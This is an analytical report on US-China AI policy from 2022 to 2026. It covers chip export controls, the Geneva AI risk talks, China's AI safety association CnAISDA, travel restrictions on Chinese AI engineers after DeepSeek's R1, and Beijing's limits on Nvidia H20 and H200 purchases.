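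The change among customers may matter more to politics inside Beijing than the money. The planners had always wanted Chinese companies to give up foreign chips, but the companies had quietly resisted because the foreign ones were better. The controls took away their best argument. In 2024, MIIT reportedly told China's telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. An operator that objected over quality would now also have to explain why it trusted an American supplier to keep delivering.

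## The Geneva talks and the founding of China's AI safety association

Washington kept tightening the chip controls after 2022. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count four expansions under President Joe Biden in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In January 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the controls would have to keep changing with the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

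Official US-China talks on AI risk failed after a single meeting. But in February 2025, some of China's most prominent scientists launched the country's AI safety association, CnAISDA, with the government's support. This suggests that US hostility alone does not weaken Chinese advocates of cooperation on AI risk.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Chinese scientists were discussing extreme AI risks with foreign colleagues before the US and Chinese governments began discussing them with each other. In May 2023, several signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, others joined Western scientists in calling for coordinated action on AI safety.

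Britain then invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although the invitation was controversial. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed it had come at the last minute. They sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at MOST and former AI scientist. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

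The Chinese government had now taken a public position on a danger its scientists wanted it to take seriously. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest conclude in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that such events made AI safety a legitimate policy subject in Beijing, though it ranked below growth. Britain and the United States also used the summit to announce the first government AI safety institutes, whose work includes testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

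Later that month, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss AI risk. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). The White House published the make-up of the American delegation in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and China's foreign ministry published that of the Chinese delegation in a post translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

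| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting technology envoy at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Other officials came from | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

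The Chinese list did not include the MSS or the police ministry. Apart from the CAC, Beijing sent diplomats and development agencies, so there is no sign that security officials had taken over AI diplomacy nineteen months after the chip controls. Yang's department led the delegation, rather than the foreign ministry's arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's AI policy. That choice suggests Beijing treated the meeting mainly as a matter of relations with Washington.

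After the talks, the US government said publicly that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese government said it had protested against US restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments announced no agreement beyond a general commitment to what Biden and Xi had already decided.

### Why the talks stalled

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

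A common explanation is that the two governments sent the wrong people to talk to each other. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

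This explanation is probably too simple. Yang was a diplomat, but four of the other Chinese bodies write AI rules or fund AI projects, and a list of agencies does not show whether they sent specialists. Not everyone agrees that the Americans were technical experts, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes the talks as conducted by generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff, without the agencies that could assess advanced models.

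Better-matched delegations would still have wanted different things. In one possible bargain, "chips for safety", Washington would ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. The United States rejected this in 2024, and Singer, who favours a dialogue, thinks it should keep rejecting it. Yang's delegation therefore had no prospect of getting what it most wanted, an easing of the controls. The controls hurt risk cooperation here by dominating the agenda, which is a different effect from shifting power to the security agencies.

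The talks might have struggled even without the controls. Sullivan said that Chinese leaders felt much less urgency than the Americans and saw losing control of AI as a rather abstract risk, because their companies were focused on practical uses. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is so uninterested in the most advanced systems or so unaware of their risks. He thinks it fell behind the American companies without choosing to.

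### Why no second round followed

After Sullivan met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in late August 2024, the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of June 2026, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

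Sullivan says that he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". The State Department envoy's post also ended with the transition. Asia Society argues that the channel collapsed because it relied on diplomats and White House staff, who leave with a president, rather than on an agency with technical knowledge and authority of its own. The two governments did not agree to resume official talks until May 2026.

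Sullivan blames his successors, but that does not explain why the Biden administration held no second round in its remaining eight months after Geneva. Chinese slowness may be part of the reason, since he also says that Xi and Wang saw the talks as a long-term process. But the clearest break came from Washington, while Beijing was still publicly willing to talk. Chinese officials who had supported the talks were left with almost nothing to show for them, without a rival agency in Beijing having to defeat them.

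### An invitation that required an institute

During the same months, American plans for a different forum were helping the scientists. The Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, due in November 2024, and China did not want to be left out. According to Sheehan, foreign AI policy specialists told the Chinese that they would need their own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some of China's leading experts then began pressing the government to create one.

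The idea already appealed to them, and in June 2024 several Chinese speakers welcomed it at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research centre with government backing. The condition for an invitation gave them an argument that could also persuade officials who did not share their fears. An official who doubted that AI could escape human control might still dislike other governments discussing it without China.

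The Party leadership also gave supporters of an institute an instruction they could cite. In July 2024, its Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, which are far from the scientists' main concerns. But a senior official in Jiangsu province soon argued in the *People's Daily* that meeting the goal required research on "frontier safety technology".

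Through the late summer and autumn, parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the new body. Singer and colleagues describe institutions appearing in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claiming to represent China's safety institute. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a national research network, which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. He later headed a separate institute for the city of Beijing.

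The government joined existing institutions in an association, which let it avoid choosing among them. Sheehan says he and others heard that the association comes under the NDRC, China's planning agency. Singer and colleagues, writing a year earlier, thought this was only a possibility. If what Sheehan heard is right, the NDRC gained a role in AI safety, as it had in AI regulation in 2023. Outsiders do not know which other agencies wanted the association or why they did not get it.

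This process was not finished in time for the meeting that had prompted it. The network of institutes launched in November 2024 without China, and CnAISDA debuted three months later at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Beijing went ahead even though it had missed the original deadline, so the invitation cannot fully explain its decision. Officials may have hoped to join the network later, and the Paris summit gave them a new occasion to present the association. This time, Sheehan reports, China received an early invitation at the level of national leaders, and it sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier.

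The episode therefore tests two American policies together. The Biden administration was restricting China's access to chips while organising a group that China wanted to join, much as Reagan combined an arms build-up with negotiations. The scientists gained recognition even with the chip controls in place, but the episode does not show whether they would have gained more without the controls, or what they would have achieved if Washington had offered only pressure.

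### What the association does

CnAISDA's members include an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two other members belong to MIIT. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tests AI systems and helps write standards. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI. It helps run more than twenty organisations, including the chip industry's association, and provides services to the military industry.

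Singer and colleagues found this last member the most surprising. They suggest it may handle administration, or that officials included it to represent industrial development among so many safety specialists. The association's name also includes both safety and development, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese.

The association's best-known figures are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented it in Paris and in a newspaper article, although its website does not mention her. A document handed out at the launch called for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for countries to work together to stop terrorists from using AI. It put the United Nations at the centre of global governance, as Chinese diplomats generally do.

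CnAISDA represents China in discussions abroad and advises the government at home. It does not test models itself, though several members do. Britain's safety institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, whereas in June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no budget or staff of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English.

A sceptic would say the association serves Chinese diplomacy and has little to do with how China governs AI. Its English-only website is good evidence for this, since a body that wanted to influence Chinese laboratories would write to them in Chinese. Singer and colleagues partly agree. They think the founders are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, but that the government supported them mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

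Experts who are useful to Chinese diplomats can still gain some influence. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry has little technical knowledge of AI and depends on outside experts, particularly those at Xue's institute at Tsinghua, where Fu is honorary dean. Those experts can help decide what Chinese diplomats say about loss of control. But the foreign ministry cannot direct the CAC, the NDRC or MIIT, so advising diplomats does not give the experts influence over the rules for Chinese models.

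### Its record since 2025

As an early test, Singer and colleagues proposed watching whether China's leaders engaged seriously with advanced AI risks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang called for a global AI governance framework at the conference, and the government issued an action plan on the subject. The association's members did the technical work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing extreme risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on deceptive AI.

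The risk of losing control of AI entered the regulatory system through the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which bodies under the CAC published in September 2025. This gave the scientists' subject an official place, but under the regulator's control. The leadership did not use the association to turn such concerns into domestic policy, and in June 2026 Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network that did no testing and whose leading figures had no formal authority to negotiate.

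Some statements by top leaders sound much more like the scientists' own. At the same conference in July 2026, Xi said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. The memo collects encouraging statements and leaves out discouraging ones. It offers no evidence of who persuaded Xi, and he could have been reacting to more powerful models rather than to Yao or Xue.

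### Did foreign contacts give the scientists influence?

The clearest case of a foreign idea being adopted in China is a set of safety commitments by AI companies. At a second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. China did not sign the governments' statement, and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign the companies' pledge at the time. An industry alliance guided by MIIT later wrote a Chinese version, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count this as a victory for the safety advocates, but the commitments are voluntary.

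Yao's career also counts against the idea that foreign contact brought scientists under suspicion in these years. He was a main organiser of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western experts issue joint warnings. In 2024, Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter. That July, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But a Turing Award winner with a letter from Xi is unusually safe, so his treatment is weak evidence about younger researchers, some of whom faced new travel limits after DeepSeek's success.

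The contacts continued despite the hostility. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, counts twelve rounds since 2019 of a dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Private foundations paid for the dialogue, so it did not depend on either government's budget. The participants also wrote a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese and updated it in January 2026.

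These meetings are evidence of the scientists' access to foreigners, which is easier to measure than their influence in Beijing. The essay acknowledges that such research seldom reaches policymakers in either country. It also points out that Chinese researchers who are close enough to the state to reach officials are more useful to foreigners who want to affect Chinese policy, but that this closeness makes it harder for those foreigners to tell whether the researchers' views are independent.

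### What the participants say about the controls

Fu Ying wrote in her article on the launch that few people could "see much promise" while geopolitical tensions overshadowed scientific collaboration. She was complaining about collaboration between countries, and did not claim that the controls had reduced scientists' influence in Beijing. She also had national interests to defend, and argued in the same article that openly available models, which Chinese companies lead in developing, have safety advantages over the closed models of leading Western companies.

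The Chinese negotiators in Geneva wanted the controls removed, so they had reason to present them as an obstacle to cooperation. Sullivan had set out the reasoning behind the controls in 2022, and in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) he says that they "should not be up for negotiation". He therefore had reason to attribute the failure in Geneva to Chinese suspicion and lack of urgency instead. Given these opposing interests, it is significant that American participants agree with the Chinese record on one point, that Beijing's delegation used the meeting to object to the controls.

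Accounts of CnAISDA's origin need similar care. Its founders gain standing abroad if foreigners believe they have the leadership's support. Singer and colleagues find the founders' claims of government backing credible but could not establish how they are connected to the government. Sheehan's account of the invitation also relies on what people told him, and Chinese experts who want more invitations have a reason to say the last one helped. The timing supports their claim, though, because public bids for an institute multiplied in the months before the network's first meeting.

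### Washington loses interest

By the time CnAISDA appeared, the United States was withdrawing its sponsorship of the international network of AI safety institutes that CnAISDA had been designed to join. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network dropped "safety" from its name that December.

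The Commerce Department also put BAAI on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2025. This made it legally awkward for American researchers to deal with one of the institutions best placed to work with them on testing models. According to Asia Society, American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended.

If the prospect of inclusion had helped the scientists, losing it should have weakened their case. CnAISDA gained no staff or powers in the following year, but this is weak evidence, because it had neither at its launch and the government may never have meant to provide them. DeepSeek also released its R1 model in January 2025, within weeks of the change in Washington. The model's release gave Chinese leaders new confidence in their AI companies and a new reason to guard the people who worked there.

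## After DeepSeek: Xi's instructions and tighter control of researchers

DeepSeek was a small company owned by a hedge fund in Zhejiang province, yet its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as the best American models. American pressure on China was growing at the time. The outgoing Biden administration had just issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which set worldwide limits on sales of advanced chips, and Donald Trump soon began a new trade war with China.

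Within weeks, Chinese officials and companies began to restrict AI researchers' foreign travel. If they acted out of fear of the United States, the restrictions are the most direct support yet for the hardening claim, because cooperation on AI risk depends on foreign contacts. But a government may also guard a successful company simply because it is valuable.

### Passports, investors and travel advice

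On 28 February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, based on a Reuters summary, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that Washington would have executives detained as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at American request during Trump's first term. The advice, which was not a formal ban, also covered travel to American allies. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* traces it to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang. People who travelled anyway had to tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

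The first reports about DeepSeek itself came in March from The Information, an American technology news site. Three people familiar with the company said that its executives had restricted foreign travel for some research staff. Two others said that the Zhejiang government was screening potential investors before they met the company's leaders. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the province told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff, and that the employees who gave up their passports had access to information that could count as state secrets.

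Both original reports rely on unnamed sources, and most later articles repeat them, so the number of articles adds little evidence. But two newsrooms described similar limits within weeks of each other, so the limits were probably real. Their scale and origin are much less certain. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* could not establish whether the company or the state had ordered employees to hand over their passports. In China, a company may take such a step because it expects officials to want it.

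### From one company to an industry

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies now required people doing advanced AI work at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) explains that academics and employees of state companies had faced such controls for years, and that the change extended them to private companies.

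In September, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, says in its summary of the report that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted staff. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), Bloomberg linked the officials' growing anxiety to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that the American company Meta had bought for $2 billion. Beijing forced Meta to undo the purchase. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC (2026) cites reports that in March the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China.

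Premier Li Qiang then signed a formal regulation on leaving and entering the country, which the government published on 31 July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). It took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules, such as those on technology exports, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's full translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The article sets no time limit on the ban. The authorities must explain a ban in writing, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

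Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials need a violation to use this power and cannot stop someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer. They add that an older law already allowed exit bans. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. The text does require officials to claim a violation, but if Chong is right, they could do so on weak grounds. The informal controls go further than the published rule, because an engineer whose employer holds their passport has usually broken no rule at all.

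Beijing restricted investment as well as people. In late April 2026, the NDRC and other agencies told AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes new rules on investment abroad, in force since 1 July, that also restrict sending technical staff across borders.

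By July 2026, DeepSeek had taken money from Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI investment fund, according to Fortune (2026). One would expect Chinese backers after official screening, but American rules limiting investment in Chinese AI would have kept many foreign investors out anyway.

### What Xi told the Politburo

On 25 April 2025, Xi led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. At such sessions, an expert briefs the leaders and Xi sets out his views, which the bureaucracy treats as instructions. The main public record of the April session is a summary by Xinhua.

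Xi called for China to master high-end chips and basic software and to build an AI system that was "independent and controllable", meaning not dependent on foreigners. China was to do this through the "new national system", another translation of the term for the state-directed mobilisation he had promoted in 2022. He also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and asked for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response, and faster work on laws and ethical guidelines. He ended by calling AI a potential "global public good" and promising help to developing countries.

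Webster and Loke's *Forum* collects interpretations from eight specialists. It was published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Paul Triolo of Asia Society reads the passage on chips as a direct response to Washington. He thinks Chinese leaders saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat and the AI Diffusion Framework as an attempt to isolate them. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, emphasises the practical uses of AI instead. She thinks Beijing expects to win the competition by spreading AI through its economy, with the market producing the main breakthroughs and the state providing support. She sees no change of strategy after DeepSeek's success.

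Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the warning about risk Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to that date and a sign that regulation was imminent. He also argues that it made CnAISDA look more influential, and that Xi borrowed "global public good" from a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Venice. Such borrowing would be good evidence that foreign contacts had given the Chinese scientists influence, but Xi had already used the phrase about Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and may have taken it from ordinary Chinese diplomacy.

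Helen Toner of Georgetown University found the speech remarkably similar to earlier ones. The summary doesn't mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, came from an older branch of the field that works on image recognition, which made him an odd choice if the leaders wanted to learn about loss of control.

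Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI offer the best-supported reading of the warning. They conclude that the speech amplified existing policy on safety without changing its direction. They note that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in such a document. But Xi had asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018, and ethics guidelines from 2021 had proposed similar monitoring. Xi also named no specific danger, and he called the opportunities "unprecedented" as well, so the word may partly reflect the symmetry common in Chinese official prose.

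Specialists disagree more sharply about AGI. Toner takes its absence from the summary as a sign that the leaders did not want to put it at the centre. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Jamestown Foundation researcher Johnson (2025) reads the same speech as a tacit endorsement. Johnson argues that Beijing's official term "new generation AI" has covered general intelligence since the 2017 plan, so Xi did not need to mention AGI. This shows that the speech allowed for AGI, but not that Xi had it in mind.

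Xi was already calling for self-reliance before the 2022 chip controls and the Diffusion Framework, so he did not get the idea from them. At a session in 2018, he called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged control over key technologies. That was six months after the United States banned American sales to ZTE, so the session is not evidence of what he would have said without American pressure.

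### How MIIT turned the speech into tasks

The industry ministry, MIIT, held a leadership meeting on 3 June to carry out Xi's instructions. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) lists the tasks set by the minister, Li Lecheng. Officials were to increase computing power, connect Chinese software with Chinese hardware, build datasets for industry and use large models in manufacturing. They were also to support promising AI companies through tax incentives, investment and open-source platforms.

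The safety tasks were to develop tools for detecting deepfakes, write ethics rules and oversee technological risk. Johnson argues that MIIT was building security into every stage of AI development, as Xi had asked. But none of the tasks he lists mentions loss of human control. At least in this ministry, Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks" had led to only a few safeguards within a large industrial programme.

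The follow-up therefore gave the development agencies a bigger programme and left the risk of losing control of AI to the CAC's safety framework of that September. The speech also increased the state's control over companies. Under a 2025 plan that Johnson describes, companies that join major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. State media had presented DeepSeek as an example of the kind of private company that deserved financing.

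### Fear of America or confidence in DeepSeek?

The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong, which would explain the travel limits without American hostility. R1 had shown that a few dozen engineers could be very valuable to the country. Officials may instead have been reacting to danger from the United States. Several details could help determine which explanation is right.

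| Detail | Expected if officials fear American hostility | Expected if they are guarding an asset | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Limits follow American measures, even when Chinese AI is behind | Limits follow Chinese successes | Most came after R1, but one founder cancelled a US trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions |
| Destinations | The United States and countries that might detain people for it | All foreign countries | The 2025 advice covered the United States and its allies; passport holds affect all travel |
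| People | Anyone with secrets or close American ties | Staff at the most successful companies | DeepSeek first, then other leading private companies |
| Measures inside China | Mainly checks for spies | Limits on investors and recruiters of any nationality | Zhejiang screened investors and stopped headhunters |
| Who is in charge | The MSS or the police | Companies, local governments and economic agencies | DeepSeek's executives, provincial officials, the NDRC and the commerce ministry |

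DeepSeek's treatment looks more like protecting an asset. A ban on headhunters protects the company from Chinese competitors as well as American ones, and US hostility gives Zhejiang no reason to screen a Chinese investor. The travel advice looks more like fear of the United States, because it singled out particular countries and officials mentioned detention. The founder's cancelled trip also supports this explanation, because it came before R1 existed. But the chip controls had been in force for more than a year by then, and the evidence is one anonymous account of one trip.

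The fear of poaching only partly supports the hardening claim. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article, links the limits on engineers to worries that Western companies were hiring away top people. Offering a Chinese engineer a large salary is not a hostile act, and neither was Meta's purchase of Manus. Such offers might become more common if relations improved, because visas and investment would be easier to arrange. Beijing would then have more reason to hold engineers' passports, the opposite of what the hardening claim predicts.

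The controls spread while fewer people were leaving and Chinese models were improving, which is easier to explain by the rising value of each engineer than by a growing exodus. The Next Web cites Stanford figures showing that the flow of AI specialists to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. The same source put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026, compared with at least 17.5 percentage points in mid-2023. The extension to families came four months after Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, although by then each country was accusing the other of stealing from its models.

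The two explanations probably work together. Officials learned from R1 whom to guard, and from their experience with Huawei and American export controls which country to worry about. If so, friendlier American policy might end the advice about the United States but leave the passport holds in place. A stronger test would be whether engineers at a company that loses its lead get their passports back while relations with Washington stay bad. If they do, officials were holding the passports because the company was valuable.

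There is little public evidence about the role of security agencies. Public reports do not identify the MSS as the body that approves these trips, and the 2026 regulation names the commerce ministry as the lead department for cases involving technology exports. The immigration authorities, which are part of the police system, enforce the bans. Security concerns clearly have more influence on decisions about researchers than before, but economic agencies and companies have carried out much of the control. Bloomberg's unnamed "government agencies" could include the MSS, in which case the shift would be closer to what the hardening claim describes.

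### What the limits cost scientists

The reports concern founders, executives and engineers, and none names a safety scientist whom officials stopped from attending a meeting abroad. The professors who lead CnAISDA may be able to travel much as before. But a foreign researcher who wants to know how a Chinese company tests its models for dangerous abilities needs to talk to the company's engineers, who now need permission to travel. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the Taipei Times. China therefore presented CnAISDA there without the head of its most famous AI company.

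Requiring researchers to report on their meetings may do more damage than refused trips. Researchers who must tell officials whom they met have reason to avoid awkward subjects, and foreign colleagues who know about the rule have reason to say less.

Formal export rules create another difficulty. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether even a conversation or remote access to a system could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to set clear limits on what travelling staff may share. They also recommend a review before a former employee joins research with a foreign partner. Safety work is hard to fit within these limits because an engineer who explains how a model learned to refuse dangerous requests may also reveal how the company trained it.

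Companies may become more cautious at home too. The Carnegie Endowment says many Chinese AI companies had been fairly free to set their own policies on extreme risks, and suggests they may now hesitate to depart from what they think the Party wants. An engineer who wants to publish a worrying test result would have to persuade managers who are already nervous about leaks.

Bloomberg expects the limits to force ambitious young researchers to choose early between a career in China and one abroad, according to InternetUA. Those who most value foreign colleagues are the most likely to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Beijing would then keep more of its senior engineers but have fewer people who know foreign researchers well enough to argue for working with them.

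## Nvidia's chips: what Beijing did when Washington relaxed its rules

If American hostility strengthens the security agencies and the advocates of self-reliance in Beijing, easing that hostility should weaken them. Two Trump administration decisions in 2025 provide a test of this. In July, the administration let Nvidia resume selling China a processor it had blocked three months earlier, and later that year it agreed to let China buy a much better one. Both times, Chinese officials discouraged or limited purchases that China's largest AI companies wanted to make.

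The first chip was the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to stay within US export controls. In April 2025, Washington began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China, as leverage in the tariff dispute, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The second was the H200, which is not Nvidia's newest chip but is good enough to train advanced models. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, the US government began considering applications one by one, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

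| Date | Washington or Nvidia | Beijing | Chinese body |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires licences for the H20, which stops sales | Has no purchases left to decide on | None |
| July 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again | Tells companies to halt new orders and summons Nvidia | CAC |
| August 2025 | Trump says Nvidia will pay the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China | Keeps urging companies to avoid the H20 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT |
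| September and October 2025 | Washington offers no new relief on chips | Tells companies to stop buying another Nvidia product and inspects shipments at ports | CAC and the customs service |
| January 2026 | Washington opens licensing for the H200, with a 25% tariff | Restricts purchases | Not publicly identified |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet; Reuters reports US approval for ten Chinese buyers | Still admits almost no H200s | Not publicly identified |
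| July and August 2026 | Nvidia delivers the first H200s | Lets in small batches under individual import licences | Not publicly identified |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 | Still withholds approval for large imports | Not publicly identified |

### The backdoor allegations

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington lifted its block, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" (again *anquan* in Chinese) in the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such a backdoor. The CAC's notice cited calls by members of the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. These members wanted to catch smugglers, but their proposal gave the CAC a reason to distrust American hardware.

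The CAC's demand for documents did not show that it had found a backdoor. Over the next few weeks, the authorities also sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. They warned most strongly against using it for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A remote off-switch would do the most damage in that work, so the stronger warning is consistent with a real security concern.

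A year later, Chinese officials let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent bring thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips into mainland China. If they had been sure that Nvidia could disable its chips, they would hardly have let two of the country's most important AI companies install more of them. They may have feared a backdoor in sensitive systems and also found the allegation useful for discouraging ordinary commercial purchases.

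When Washington allowed H20 sales, Beijing had to decide who could buy the chip, a decision no Chinese agency had needed to make while sales were blocked. The CAC, China's internet regulator, acted first. The relaxation therefore gave a security agency a say over chip purchases, the opposite of what the hardening claim predicts. A defender of the claim could reply that officials took the CAC's warnings seriously only because earlier controls had led them to distrust American suppliers.

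The CAC kept this role into the autumn. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia product made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports, partly to make sure companies obeyed.

### Did Lutnick's remarks cause the crackdown?

On 15 July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the new policy on CNBC. He said the United States was selling China only its "fourth best" chip and wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware, which quotes the interview, notes that the word "addicted" has strong cultural undertones in China, where Britain went to war in the nineteenth century to keep selling opium.

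Few hostile American statements have been linked so directly to decisions by named Chinese agencies. In August, the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found the remarks "insulting" and that regulators had responded by pushing harder against the H20. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* names the regulators as the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, within a week of the interview the CAC gave ByteDance, Alibaba and others informal instructions, known as "window guidance", to halt new H20 orders on security grounds.

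The evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Engadget, Tom's Hardware and Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* all rely on the Financial Times, which attributed the claim about the leaders' reaction to two unnamed people. Bloomberg learned of the notices from its own sources, so the guidance was very probably real, but the motive is much less certain. People close to the regulators might also prefer to say that an American insult provoked the guidance than that it was meant to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition.

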